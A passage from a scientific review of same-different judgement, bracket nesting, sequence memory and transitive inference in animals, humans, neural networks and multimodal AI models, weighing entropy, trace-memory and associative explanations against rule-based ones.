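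A simpler perceptual cue might still explain these results. Sixteen copies of an icon on a grid make a more regular pattern than 16 different icons, and the two kinds of display differed in spatial frequency, the measure at issue in the dispute over bees. Young and Wasserman removed this difference almost entirely by shifting each icon a small random distance, and the pigeons did just as well as before.

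### Baboons and people

Wasserman, Fagot and Young, in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, report much the same pattern in six baboons. The animals transferred to new icons, gave graded responses to mixed arrays, and responded the same way when the experimenters shifted or blurred the icons. Entropy again described the responses better than the rival measures.

When Young and Wasserman gave people the pigeons' task, 80% chose "same" almost exclusively for uniform arrays and "different" for everything else. The other 20% gave graded responses, as the pigeons had. In later experiments every array was mixed, so people could not succeed just by noticing whether an array had any variety. Those who had learned to distinguish arrays with 1 bit of entropy from arrays with 3 bits then responded to new arrays much as entropy predicted.

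Even then, about half of the people tested with different numbers of icons seemed to use *relative entropy*, but none of the pigeons used it. Relative entropy is the entropy of a display divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of items. Two different icons have 1 bit out of a possible 1, and sixteen different icons have 4 out of a possible 4. Both displays have a relative entropy of 1, so someone who uses this measure has no trouble with pairs.

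Entropy could also explain success on a task that looks more abstract. In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught two baboons to look at an array of 16 pictures, either all the same or all different, and then choose which of two arrays of other pictures showed the same relation. The baboons could have done this by comparing relations, or by matching low entropy with low and high with high. Tests with fewer pictures and with mixtures of same and different pictures suggested that entropy played a key part. Two people who did the task behaved partly like the baboons, and Fagot and colleagues suggest that people use additional processes.

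### Pigeons that manage with less variety

Pigeons can easily tell apart some displays that differ little in entropy, which suggests that they don't judge only by entropy. Robert Cook's group trained pigeons with textures of several hundred small elements. In "same" displays all the elements were identical, and in "different" displays one patch consisted of a second kind of element. If the patch makes up an eighth of the texture, the entropy is only 0.54 bits, about half that of two different icons. The pigeons learned this task with little difficulty. Young and Wasserman accept that these birds probably learned to look for an odd region. Such a region has a visible border, but entropy doesn't depend on where the elements are, so it would be the same if the odd ones were scattered.

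Pigeons can also learn with pairs. Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright showed them one photograph and then another. The birds had to peck the second photograph if it matched the first, and a white square if it didn't. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that pigeons trained on many photographs learned the task very well and transferred it to new ones. Transfer improves as the number of training pictures grows. *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* describes a fish that had learned to sort pairs made from six shapes but failed with new shapes. Applying this finding about training pictures, the experimenters gave the fish 25 more sessions with 60 new shapes.

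These results do not refute the entropy explanation for the 16-icon experiments. Pairs have an entropy of either 0 or 1 bit, so a pigeon trained on pairs could learn a threshold between those values. But the entropy of a pair does not depend on how many other pairs the bird has seen, so entropy alone cannot explain why more training pictures improve transfer. A more likely explanation is that a bird trained on few pictures can learn the correct response to each pair, which is impractical with a large set.

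### Newly hatched ducklings

Pigeons need thousands of rewarded trials to learn the relation, but ducklings seem to pick it up without any reward. They do so through imprinting, in which a newly hatched duckling learns to follow a moving object it has seen, normally its mother. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) showed ducklings a pair of moving objects that were either the same or different, and later offered them two new pairs, one of each kind. Of the ducklings tested on shape, 32 of 47 preferred the pair with the relation they had seen before, as did 45 of the 66 tested on colour.

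Both figures are about 68%. Ducklings with no real preference would do at least that well about 1% of the time in the shape test and about 0.2% of the time in the colour test. But this calculation assumes that each duckling's preference is known, when the experimenters have to infer it from the duckling's many movements towards both pairs. If one duckling approaches the matching pair in 51 of 100 movements and another in 90, a simple count records both equally as preferring the matching pair.

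The published criticism concerned this step. Hupé (2017) argued in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"* that a more robust analysis cast doubt on the conclusions, and Langbein and Puppe also objected to the statistics. Martinho and Kacelnik replied in *Response to Comments on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"* that their method was still the most appropriate for their data and design. A new experiment with the analysis fixed in advance would be more persuasive than either argument.

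Even if the preference is real, the ducklings may have learned how varied the pair was. To examine this possibility, the original researchers tested whether ducklings can imprint on variety. In *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019) exposed 12 ducklings to cubes whose faces had nine squares in five colours, and another 12 to cubes of a single colour. A further 12 saw no cubes before the test. Each duckling then chose between a new multicoloured cube and a new plain one. In the first of five tests, 10 of the 12 ducklings that had seen multicoloured cubes preferred the multicoloured one. The preference faded in later tests, probably because the ducklings were still young enough to imprint on the test cubes.

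Martinho-Truswell and colleagues concede that pairs of identical and different objects also differ in variety and symmetry, and that the ducklings in the 2016 study may have responded to either. Their own results only partly fit the variety explanation. Ducklings that had seen plain cubes did not prefer plain ones and behaved much like those that had seen none. If the same held for pairs, ducklings imprinted on identical objects should have shown little preference in the 2016 study, so the separate scores for "same" and "different" ducklings matter more than the combined count. The cubes were also an easier test of variety, because five colours spread over nine squares have about 2 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a pair of different objects.

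### From failure to transfer in neural networks

*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) compared artificial networks unfavourably with the ducklings. It tested convolutional networks, then the standard kind for recognising photographs, which apply small filters across a picture to detect local features such as edges. Ricci and colleagues gave the networks pictures of two random black-and-white patterns and labelled the same pictures for two tasks. The networks easily learned to classify the patterns as side by side or one above the other, but learning to detect whether they matched was much harder. When the picture was larger, so that the patterns could lie in more places, more than half of the training runs on the matching task never rose above chance, even with 20 million training images.

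Making the patterns larger did not hurt performance, although it greatly increased the number of possible patterns. Ricci and colleagues inferred that the networks were learning a separate template for each pair of positions rather than a general rule.

Later networks did much better. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, used vision transformers, which can relate any part of a picture directly to any other. Those trained from scratch stayed at chance. But one that was first trained to match photographs with captions, then trained on the same–different task with black outlines of random squiggles, averaged 97.8% accuracy on three other kinds of image: handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. One training run in five did substantially worse.

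The network's accuracy depended heavily on the images it was trained on. After training on photographs of objects, it was right 100% of the time on new photographs but only 50% of the time on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues found that vision transformers tend to compare colour or texture when these are available, and squiggles have neither. A network can therefore learn to compare two objects using only some of their features.

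Convolutional networks can learn the relation too, with a different kind of training. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained them on ten types of shape. Ordinary training left them around chance on most types. In *meta-learning*, the network practises on a few labelled examples and then answers questions about others, and the training procedure adjusts its starting weights so that the practice helps more. Trained this way on the same pictures, a six-layer network reached about 95% accuracy on seven of the ten types when each was left out of training. It did less well on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. If it also practised on a few labelled examples of the new type before the test, it was in a similar position to the budgerigars that received food during transfer.

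Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, offer a theory of why some networks transfer and others don't. In "rich" learning, the features that a network computes internally change a great deal during training. In "lazy" learning they hardly change, and the network only learns to combine the features it started with. For a simple network that receives two lists of numbers, Tong and Pehlevan wrote down a solution by hand. Let u be the total of the first list and v the total of the second. The network calculates

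|u + v| − ρ|u − v|,

and answers "same" if the result is positive. If the lists are identical, u − v is zero and the answer is right. If they differ, u − v is almost never zero, and a large weight ρ usually makes the result negative. With random lists and ρ = 10, the network correctly answers "different" about 94% of the time.

Richly trained networks developed weights of this kind. Tong and Pehlevan estimate that with such weights, five training items are enough for about 97% accuracy on new items. A lazy network needs many more, and doubling the length of the lists can multiply that number by up to four. They suggest that pigeons may resemble lazy networks and people rich ones, but they call this speculation and note that nobody can yet measure richness directly in a living brain. More richness was not always better, since their richest network did worst on real photographs.

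Current models that process both pictures and text can also choose a relation over familiar objects. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures with a shared pattern, such as small–large–small, and gave both the same made-up name. The models then had to choose which of two further pictures the name also applied to. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other had familiar objects but broke the pattern. When answering directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time, or 83% when asked to reason step by step.

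Variety alone could not have guided all of these choices, because small–large–small and small–small–large differ only in order and so have the same entropy, 0.92 bits. But some models, like the pigeons, did better with more objects. InternVL3-14B, a mid-sized model, chose the pattern 10% of the time when each picture had 2 objects and 83% of the time when each had 20.

### Is variety a rival to sameness or a part of it?

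Wasserman, Young and Castro (2021), in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, conclude that the same–different concept is based on entropy in pigeons, baboons and people. Sceptics can take the same evidence to show that pigeons have no such concept and merely detect variety. The two sides disagree partly about what detecting variety involves.

Entropy depends only on how many icons there are of each type, not on what they look like, so it is a relation among items rather than a perceptual cue like edge length. To respond to it, an animal would normally have to treat two copies of an icon as the same and two different icons as different, so detecting variety would involve comparing items.

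An animal that detects variety can also sort displays into "same" and "different" if it puts its dividing line just above zero variety. Most people seem to draw the line there. Young and Wasserman's pigeons had no reason to, because any line between 0 and 4 bits would have earned them all the available food. Their mistakes with pairs may therefore result from where they drew the line rather than from an inability to tell two icons apart. This explanation fits the success of Katz and Wright's pigeons, whose training required a line between 0 and 1 bit.

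Variety would be a distinct alternative to same and different if an animal or network could detect it without comparing items. Tong and Pehlevan describe how a lazy network might do so. If each item is a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive, the sum of two identical items is typically further from zero than the sum of two different ones. A network could therefore do better than chance using only the sum's distance from zero.

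Pigeons probably do compare items, because they can also learn the task when icons appear one at a time and no single picture shows any variety. To do this, they must remember earlier icons and relate later ones to them. In *Successive Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman trained four pigeons on lists of 16 icons. At first the birds were right only 57% of the time with new icons, but after training on a second set they were right 73% of the time with a third.

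Entropy alone accounted for 68% of the variation in responses to these lists. A model that added fading memory and a gradual build-up of evidence accounted for 89%, although adding parts to a model usually improves its fit somewhat. The build-up explains why the pigeons' accuracy on lists of identical icons fell towards chance as the lists got shorter, even though the entropy of such lists is always 0. One match was apparently not enough for a pigeon to answer "same", although it should have been under the rule.

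## The order of responses: crows, monkeys and nested brackets

In most of the experiments so far, the animal had only two responses to choose from, so it could often choose correctly by following a cue or guessing. *Origins of Hierarchical Logical Reasoning* (Dedhe, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2023) recommends making the subject produce a whole sequence instead, because there are many wrong sequences and different strategies lead to different ones. It also warns that nested behaviour need not come from a mental process that uses nesting, and experiments with brackets have led to a dispute about this.

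### Four brackets to put in order

In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) showed subjects four brackets in random places, on a touchscreen or on printed cards. The subjects had to touch them in an order that put one matched pair inside another, { ( ) } for one list and { [ ] } for a second, and a wrong touch ended the trial. Each opening bracket had its own partner of the same shape and colour, unlike the A's and B's that the starlings heard.

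A subject can memorise each list as four items in a fixed order. The researchers therefore mixed in transfer trials that combined the inner pairs of the two lists, which had never appeared together. They accepted any order on these trials, so the subject could not learn the correct order from them.

Four brackets can come in 24 orders. Six of these make up the three main types of response.

| Response | Orders | Strategy it suggests |
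|---|---|---|
| Centre-embedded | ( [ ] ) or [ ] | putting one pair inside the other |
| Crossed | ( [ ) ] or [ ( ] ) | remembering where each bracket came in training |
| Tail-embedded | [ ] or [ ] | remembering which bracket followed which |

In training, both of these opening brackets came second and both closing brackets came third. A subject that remembers only positions will touch the two opening brackets and then the two closing brackets, with each pair in either order. Half of its responses will be centre-embedded by accident and half will be crossed. Producing centre-embedded orders more often than the chance rate of 2 in 24 is therefore weak evidence of nesting, and it matters more whether they outnumber crossed orders.

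The subjects were ten US adults, 50 US children aged three to five, three rhesus macaques, and 37 adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. Only the Tsimane' used the cards. The US adults produced a centre-embedded order on 224 of 240 transfer trials. The table gives the results for the other groups and for the crows described below.

| Subjects | Transfer responses | Centre-embedded | Crossed |
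|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' adults | 251 | 157 | 56 |
| US children | 500 | 217 | 84 |
| Macaques, first test | 180 | 47 | 50 |
| Macaques, after two more lists | 200 | 49 | 19 |
| Crows, first test | 212 | 80 | 38 |

At first the macaques responded as memory for positions predicts. After training on two more lists, they produced about the same share of centre-embedded orders but far fewer crossed ones. The average again combines animals that responded differently. Horatio favoured centre-embedded over crossed orders by 26 to 9 and Beyoncé by 22 to 6, while Coltrane gave a tail-embedded order on 33 of 50 trials.

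Ferrigno and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how likely each subject was to be using each of 12 strategies, allowing for slips. The estimated probability of a recursive strategy was 48% for Beyoncé, higher than for two thirds of the human participants. But the model identifies a strategy by the order it produces, such as "open, matching close, open, matching close". The later argument was about two ways of arriving at the same order, which the model can't distinguish.

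### Two crows

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, gave the task to two carrion crows. The birds had no experience with sequences, so they first practised pecking photographs of a flower, a car, a tree and a bird in order. They then learned { } and { [ ] }, and one trial in ten became a transfer trial on which any order earned food.

Of the 212 transfer responses, 80 were centre-embedded, 38 were crossed, 17 were tail-embedded and 77 were none of these. The crows favoured nesting over crossing by about two to one, without the extra lists that the macaques had needed. But most of the difference came from one bird. Based on the percentages for each crow, one produced 47 centre-embedded orders and 16 crossed ones, and the other produced 33 and 22. A bird choosing between the two types at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 33 to 22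 about 18% of the time.

In a second experiment, the crows trained on the lists < [ ] > and [ ( ) ], and the transfer trials combined < > with ( ). The crows gave a centre-embedded order on 184 of 253 trials and a crossed one on 13. Nearly all the centre-embedded orders were < ( ) > rather than ( < > ), which Liao and colleagues took as a hint that the birds were sensitive to which pair belonged outside.

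A crow could also produce the nested order by remembering each bracket's position in training, where < came first, ( second, ) third and > fourth. Liao and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude this.

### Peck by peck

In 2023 the psychologists Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot proposed that the crows could have produced nested orders by associative learning. They had made a similar argument about baboons in *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints* (Rey, Perruchet and Fagot, 2012). After intensive training on pairs of shapes, the baboons spontaneously responded in a centre-embedded order.

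The bracket task was meant to avoid this problem. Colour and shape already show which brackets belong together, so nobody had to train the animals on separate pairs. Ferrigno and colleagues also drew a border around every closing bracket so that subjects would not have to tell ( from ) by direction alone. The crows' brackets had the same borders. Rey and Fagot's explanation, which Lind and Jon-And set out in their review, starts from those borders.

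1. In training, a bordered bracket was never correct at the start. The crow therefore pecks one of the two brackets without a border, say (.
2. A bordered bracket was never correct in second place either, so the crow pecks [.
3. Only bordered brackets are left, and the border no longer helps. But in training ] always came straight after [, so the crow pecks ].
4. The crow has learned not to peck a bracket twice, which leaves only ).

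The result is ( [ ] ). If the crow starts with [, the same steps give [ ]. The crow never has to represent one pair as inside another.

In *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, a Scientific American article on the study, Diana Liao replied to Rey that the borders could not be the full explanation. A crow that had learned only to leave bordered brackets until last would cross the pairs as often as it nested them. That is true, but it leaves out the other half of the explanation, the habit of pecking ] after [, which makes nesting more likely than crossing at the third peck.

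The second peck is harder for Rey and Fagot to explain. In training, ) always came straight after (, so a crow that started with ( and followed this habit would peck ) next and end up with a tail-embedded order. Their account works only if the habit of avoiding borders is stronger at the second peck, but both habits had been perfectly reliable in training. If the other habit is stronger, the crow behaves like Coltrane. An explanation that fits Horatio and Coltrane equally well is subject to the penalty for flexibility described earlier, unless something determines in advance which habit is stronger.

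Ferrigno and colleagues anticipated a combination of this kind and tested their macaques with new brackets, so that no bracket had a trained partner. Each monkey worked through 30 new lists. Any order was accepted in the first five trials with each list, and after that only centre-embedded orders earned a reward. The monkey moved on to the next list once it got 7 out of 10 right. In the first five trials, the three monkeys made 135 centre-embedded responses and 109 crossed ones. The reported probability of such a result by chance is 5%, but this counts only deviations in favour of nesting. The probability is about 11% if deviations in both directions are counted. Only one monkey, Beyoncé, clearly preferred centre-embedded orders, by 34 responses to 16.

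Her result counts against trained partners. It is weaker evidence for nesting, because an easier rule works with any brackets and always gives a nested order when there are two pairs. Under this rule, which is also a real rule, the animal touches the two brackets without borders, then the bordered one that looks like the bracket it has just touched, then the one that is left.

### Three pairs

Liao and colleagues turned to longer lists because combinations of simple strategies should be less successful on them. Their crows learned { [ ] } and < [ ] >. The two square pairs differed in colour, as did the two round pairs. The transfer lists recombined the six pairs. On *swap* trials the crow saw one outer, one middle and one inner pair, but not all from the same training list. On *joint* trials it saw two pairs from the same position, such as both outer pairs, along with a third pair.

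The crows nested all three pairs correctly on 313 of 482 swap trials (65%) and 266 of 863 joint trials (31%). Only 6 of the 720 possible orders are nested, so random pecking would succeed less than 1% of the time.

Swap trials provide little evidence about the crows' strategy, since each bracket still has its own trained position. Liao and colleagues rely on the joint trials, where trained positions conflict. They call the above-chance score there compelling evidence of a recursive strategy, and report that a simple model based on positions did not explain the crows' data.

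However, a crow that remembers only positions would also do far better than 1% on joint trials. On a trial with { }, < > and the inner pair ( ), the trained positions put { and < before (, and ) before } and >. They don't determine the order of { and <, or of } and >. If the crow chooses both orders at random, half of its responses will be nested, as in { < ( ) > }, and half will cross the outer pairs, as in { < ( ) } >. Assuming that it makes other mistakes as often as on swap trials, it should score half of 65%, or about 32%, which is close to the actual score of 31%.

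A crow that follows a nesting rule should not have this difficulty. It can start with either outer pair as long as it closes the brackets in reverse order, so its score should stay near 65% unless the unfamiliar combinations confuse it in some other way.

Lind and Jon-And expect Rey and Fagot's explanation to cover the three-pair experiment too, but do not work out how. Trained partners should help mainly when two of the three pairs are inner pairs. In that case, the partner of the last opening bracket came directly after it in training, which resolves the tie correctly and should bring the score back to about 65%. With two outer pairs, trained partners do not resolve the tie.

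Liao and colleagues report a separate score for each position they manipulated, combining swap and joint trials. The predictions below assume that other mistakes are equally common on all lists and that each position had the same ratio of swap to joint trials.

| Explanation | Joint trials | Inner pairs changed | Outer pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Trained positions only | 32% | 44% | 44% |
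| Trained positions and partners | 43% or more | 65% | 44% |
| *The crows* | 31% | 45.5% | 40.8% |

Trained positions alone come closest to explaining the results. If the animals had relied on trained partners, inner pairs should have had a large advantage, but they did not, which counts against Rey and Fagot's explanation. However, positions alone do not explain why one crow favoured nesting by 47 to 16 in the first experiment. That crow may have used trained partners or nesting when there were two pairs, then switched to positions when the lists grew longer.

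This conclusion depends on what counts as a crossed response. If the crows used positions, half-crossed orders such as { < } > should be about as common on joint trials as nested ones, so there should be well over 200 of them. Liao and colleagues classify only 14 responses in the whole experiment as crossed. If that category covers only complete crossing, as in { < ( } > ), the half-crossed orders could be among the roughly 750 responses that fitted none of the three types. If it also covers half-crossed orders, positions cannot explain the joint trials, and the fall from 65% to 31% needs another explanation. Counting the half-crossed orders separately would decide between these possibilities.

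A better experiment would move from two pairs of brackets to three, all of them new. Suppose an animal touches the three opening brackets first. If it relies on the positions and partners it learned in training, it will have to guess the order of the closing brackets and should nest them correctly one time in six. If it matches the last opening bracket and then guesses, it should succeed half the time. If it has learned to close the pairs in reverse order, it should be right nearly every time.

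Liao and colleagues decided against testing an untrained depth of nesting because even children struggle with it. They compare the difficulty to that of learning to count, where a child who understands "one" takes months to understand "two".

### How adults remember the order

Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, ran this kind of test on 100 adults. The test used pairs of identical shapes, one blue and one red. Half of the participants learned nested orders, such as blue moon, blue crown, red crown, red moon. The other half learned crossed orders, in which the red shapes repeat the order of the blue ones. The participants then had to order four, six and eight new shapes. At each length, they had five trials without correction and then trained at that length.

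| Shapes | Correct, nested group | Correct, crossed group | Expected from "blue before red" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 86% | 50% |
| 6 | 44% | 76% | 17% |
| 8 | 55% | 72% | 4% |

The nested group's score fell sharply at six shapes. Some people had probably learned a rule that works only for four, such as "blue before red, and make the first and last shapes match". With six shapes, that rule leaves the order of two red ones to guesswork and succeeds half the time, so the average of 44% does not show that people had learned anything more general. With eight shapes, the rule would succeed only 17% of the time, but the group scored 55%, having by then practised with six shapes but not with eight.

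Rey told Scientific American that associative learning can most likely explain this ability even in people. Such learning could not depend on particular items, because no shape in these tests had a trained partner or position.

In the nested group, 16% of responses to six shapes were fully crossed, whereas fewer than 1% of the crossed group's responses were nested. This difference in mistakes is surprising if people remember the blue shapes in a *stack*, a memory that returns the last item first. Linguists have often assumed a stack for centre-embedding because nesting requires the items in reverse order. A *queue* returns the first item first, so it suits crossed orders better.

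Response times provide a further test of whether somebody is using a stack or a queue. Suppose they have touched a blue moon, crown and heart, and must now touch the red shapes in reverse order. With a stack, the shape they need is always on top, so the touches should come at an even pace. With a queue, they have to go past the moon and crown to reach the heart, then start again and go past the moon to reach the crown, and then take the moon. Each search is shorter than the last, so the touches should speed up.

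With six shapes, the interval between touches in the second half of a correct nested sequence shrank by about 137 milliseconds with each touch, compared with about 36 for a crossed sequence. With eight shapes, it shrank by about 186 milliseconds for nested sequences and 82 for crossed ones. Ferrigno and colleagues left out the pause before the first red shape, which could include time spent preparing for the second half.

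They also built two models, one with a stack and one with a queue, and fitted both to each person's errors and response times. The models allowed for three sources of error: using the wrong rule, forgetting the order and not paying attention. The queue fitted much better for the nested group. The stack fitted somewhat better for the crossed group, which no theory had predicted. It did so because people paused longer before the first red shape as the lists grew. But the nested group did too, and both groups also took longer to touch the first blue shape, where neither model predicts a delay. Ferrigno and colleagues suggest that people were simply looking over a fuller screen. This is plausible, but they added the explanation after seeing the results.

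By the queue model's estimate, using the wrong rule caused errors on about 12% of trials in the nested group and 6% in the crossed group. Forgetting contributed substantially to the difference between the groups only with eight shapes. So the nested rule was harder both to learn and to carry out.

Producing a nested sequence therefore doesn't show that an animal or network has a stack, even when it has learned the rule. Ferrigno and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to natural language, where the embedded clause also describes the noun before it. In "the dog the cat scratched barked", for example, "the cat scratched" describes the dog.

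Liao and colleagues measured how consistently the crows chose the same bracket at each place in a six-peck sequence. Consistency declined towards the end, which they attribute to the limits of working memory. But a crow that always nested would be as consistent about its last bracket as about its first, because the first determines the last. The decline therefore shows that the crows departed from nesting, either because they forgot what they had pecked or because they never had a rule for closing the pairs. The time between pecks could help distinguish these explanations. A crow that searches its memory of the opening brackets should speed up over the closing ones, as the adults did. A crow that relies on trained partners should be quickest when the next bracket directly followed the previous one in training.

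## Models that reproduce the behaviour without the rule

Rey and Fagot explained the crows' nested brackets in words but did not specify which of two habits would be stronger at the second peck. With a computer model, they would have had to specify this, because a program cannot run until every quantity in it has a value. Running a model turns the claim that association could produce a behaviour into predicted scores, some of which may turn out wrong. The nine-neuron bee model produced such predictions for a perceptual cue. Other researchers have simulated animals that tell sequences apart, choose between items they have never seen together, and hide food for later.

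### A memory that does not store order

In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) proposed that animals store a trace of each stimulus rather than the order of stimuli as such. In their trace memory model, each trace has a strength, m, between 0 and 1. While the stimulus is present, m rises at the rate r₁(1 − m), so it approaches 1 more and more slowly. While the stimulus is absent, m falls at the rate r₂m and approaches 0.

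Suppose that playing a sound raises its trace four fifths of the way to 1, and that the trace halves while another sound plays. After the sequence AB, A's trace has risen to 0.8 and then fallen to 0.4, while B's trace is 0.8. After BA, the values are reversed. An animal can therefore tell AB from BA although nothing in its memory records which sound came first.

The model assumes that two sequences are harder to tell apart the closer their traces are. If we plot the trace of A against the trace of B, AB lies 0.98 from AA, 0.57 from BA and 0.43 from BB. An animal that earns food for responding to AB should therefore learn to ignore AA most easily and BB least easily, and dogs and pigeons showed this order in experiments. If the animals instead remembered which stimulus came first and which came second, AA and BB should be equally hard, because each differs from AB in one place, and BA should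 be easiest, because it differs in both. Ghirlanda and colleagues gave people the pigeons' task and found no great difference between the three sequences. People were over 95% correct within 25 trials per sequence, whereas the pigeons had reached 85% after 1,000.

The model was published with a review of 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In experiments with sequences of two or three stimuli, animals scored about 8 percentage points lower when the sequences they had to tell apart ended with the same stimulus, and 18 points lower when the last two stimuli were the same. Pigeons in one experiment learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but made almost no progress in telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000. Sixty-eight sets of results were detailed enough for the model to be fitted to them. The average correlation between predicted and observed responses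 was 0.88, and the average error was about 6 percentage points.

The model also predicts that animals will have trouble telling AB from BA when the first stimulus lasts much longer than the second. The longer stimulus leaves a stronger trace, which makes up for the extra fading, so AB and BA end up with similar traces. This difficulty would be odd in an animal that stored order. In an experiment by MacDonald where chance was 16%, pigeons scored about 50% when both stimuli lasted equally long, but only about 25% when the first lasted eight times as long as the second, despite more training.

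Other experiments support the idea that traces fade. In delayed matching, an animal sees one stimulus, waits, and then has to choose it from two stimuli. According to *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, birds and non-human mammals learn to do this almost perfectly when there is no delay, but their scores drop quickly as the delay grows.

Slow learning supports the model less strongly than finding that some sequences are harder than others in the order the model predicts. Reindl and colleagues showed 13 chimpanzees a person dropping two items into a tube, each either a paper ball or a treat. The chimpanzees had to point to the tube only if the ball went in first and the treat second. One reached the required score, after 324 trials. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, count this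 as further evidence that apes struggle with order. But an animal that stored order badly, or took a long time to work out what the experimenter wanted, would also learn slowly. Lind and colleagues say that comparing the difficulty of different pairs of sequences would be a more powerful test.

### Zebra finches and the last three sounds

In *Rule learning by zebra finches in an artificial language learning task* (2013), van Heijningen, Chen and colleagues trained zebra finches to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. Eight of ten birds succeeded, after about 25,000 trials on average. With strings of four sounds, the birds generally went against the rule "the first and last sounds are the same", responding to ABAB and BABA but seldom to ABBA or BAAB.

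The trace model predicts this. It scores each string by its average distance from the strings that earned no food, minus its average distance from those that did, and predicts more responses to strings with higher scores. The table uses the same rates as before. It lists only strings that end in A, because swapping A and B throughout a string doesn't change its score.

| String | Food in training? | Trace of A | Trace of B | Score |
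|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | yes | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| BABA | test string | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ABBA | test string | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| BBA | no | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| BBAA | test string | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| BAA | no | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

Each test string leaves almost the same traces as its last three sounds alone, because by the end the first sound has either faded or merged with a later copy of itself. BABA therefore resembles ABA, which earned food, while ABBA resembles BBA, which did not.

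The birds also responded even less to AABB and BBAA than to ABBA and BAAB. Van Heijningen and colleagues inferred that the birds were avoiding repeated sounds, since BBAA contains two repeats and ABBA only one. But the trace model predicts the same order without detecting repeats. The string AABA would have distinguished the two explanations. It contains a repeat, but its traces are nearly identical to those of ABA, so a bird using traces should respond to it and a bird avoiding repeats should not. The experimenters played AABA to two birds, but only after further training had changed what the birds knew.

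In that further training, ABBA and BAAB also earned food, while ABAB, BABA, AABB and BBAA did not. Avoiding repeats no longer worked, but comparing the first and last sounds still did. The original six strings had the same consequences as before, yet by the ninth day the birds' responses to the four that earned nothing had risen from 12% to 55%. The trace model explains part of this rise. BBA leaves nearly the same traces as ABBA, so food for ABBA should also encourage responses to BBA. But it should not encourage responses to BAA, because the similar string BBAA earned nothing. On the ninth day, one bird responded to 79% of presentations of the four strings. If all four played equally often, it must have responded to more than half of the ABBs and BAAs, even if it responded to every AAB and BBA. The model describes what birds do once their responses have stabilised, so temporary confusion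 doesn't refute it.

The end of the training is a bigger problem for the model. Lind and Jon-And say that the birds generally failed to learn strings with such similar traces, as the model predicts. But two of the five birds that continued succeeded, after 36,112 and 52,474 trials. Of the other three, two did not improve with further training and one left the experiment for health reasons. Only ABA earned food at this stage, but with the rates in the table the model gives ABA, BBA and BABA practically the same score, so an animal that worked exactly like the model could not have passed.

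These two birds had not learned the rule either, because neither responded consistently to new strings with matching ends. One rejected every new string, so it had probably memorised the strings that earned food. Memorising them requires more than fading traces, though perhaps not much more. If the bird could also sense a string's length, it would only have to compare BABA with other strings of four sounds.

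### Choosing B over D

Suppose a pigeon learns to peck coloured light A rather than B, B rather than C, C rather than D, and D rather than E. If it then prefers B the first time it sees B and D together, psychologists call its choice *transitive inference*, because B over D follows from B over C and C over D. They test this pair because B and D each earned food in one pair and nothing in another, whereas A always earned food and E never did. Monkeys, crows, pigeons, fish and wasps have passed such tests, according to *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference* (Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues, 2023).

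An animal could also choose correctly without putting the items in order. In the *value transfer* account, an item that earns nothing in a pair gains some value from the partner that does earn food. Let an item's own value be the share of its training trials on which it was the correct choice, and suppose that a fifth of the correct partner's own value transfers. If all four pairs are equally common, A has a value of 1, and B, C and D have 0.5 each. Then

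total value of B = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7,

total value of D = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

B gained extra value from A, which always earned food, while D gained it from C, which earned food only half the time. A pigeon that pecks whichever light has the higher value will choose B without comparing C with anything.

Changing how often each pair appears would test this account. If D appears with E ten times as often as with C, D is the correct choice on 10 of every 11 of its trials. Its own value rises to 0.91 and its total to 1.01, so the pigeon should now prefer D to B. An animal that had ordered the items would still prefer B, because the extra trials don't change the order.

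Lazareva and Wasserman gave pigeons many extra trials with D and E, and the birds still chose B over D more often than chance. Camarena and colleagues report that such extra training usually fails to produce a preference for D, with one exception. Weaver and colleagues used random rewards in some of the pairs to control for value transfer, and this also made no difference to the choice of B.

Hooded crows chose B over D when the feedback after each choice was ordered, but not when it was constant, as Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2023) describe in *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons*. This difference in feedback should not matter to a bird that chooses only by how often each item earned food. But the ordered feedback might have given the items graded values, so the result doesn't show that the crows reasoned about the order.

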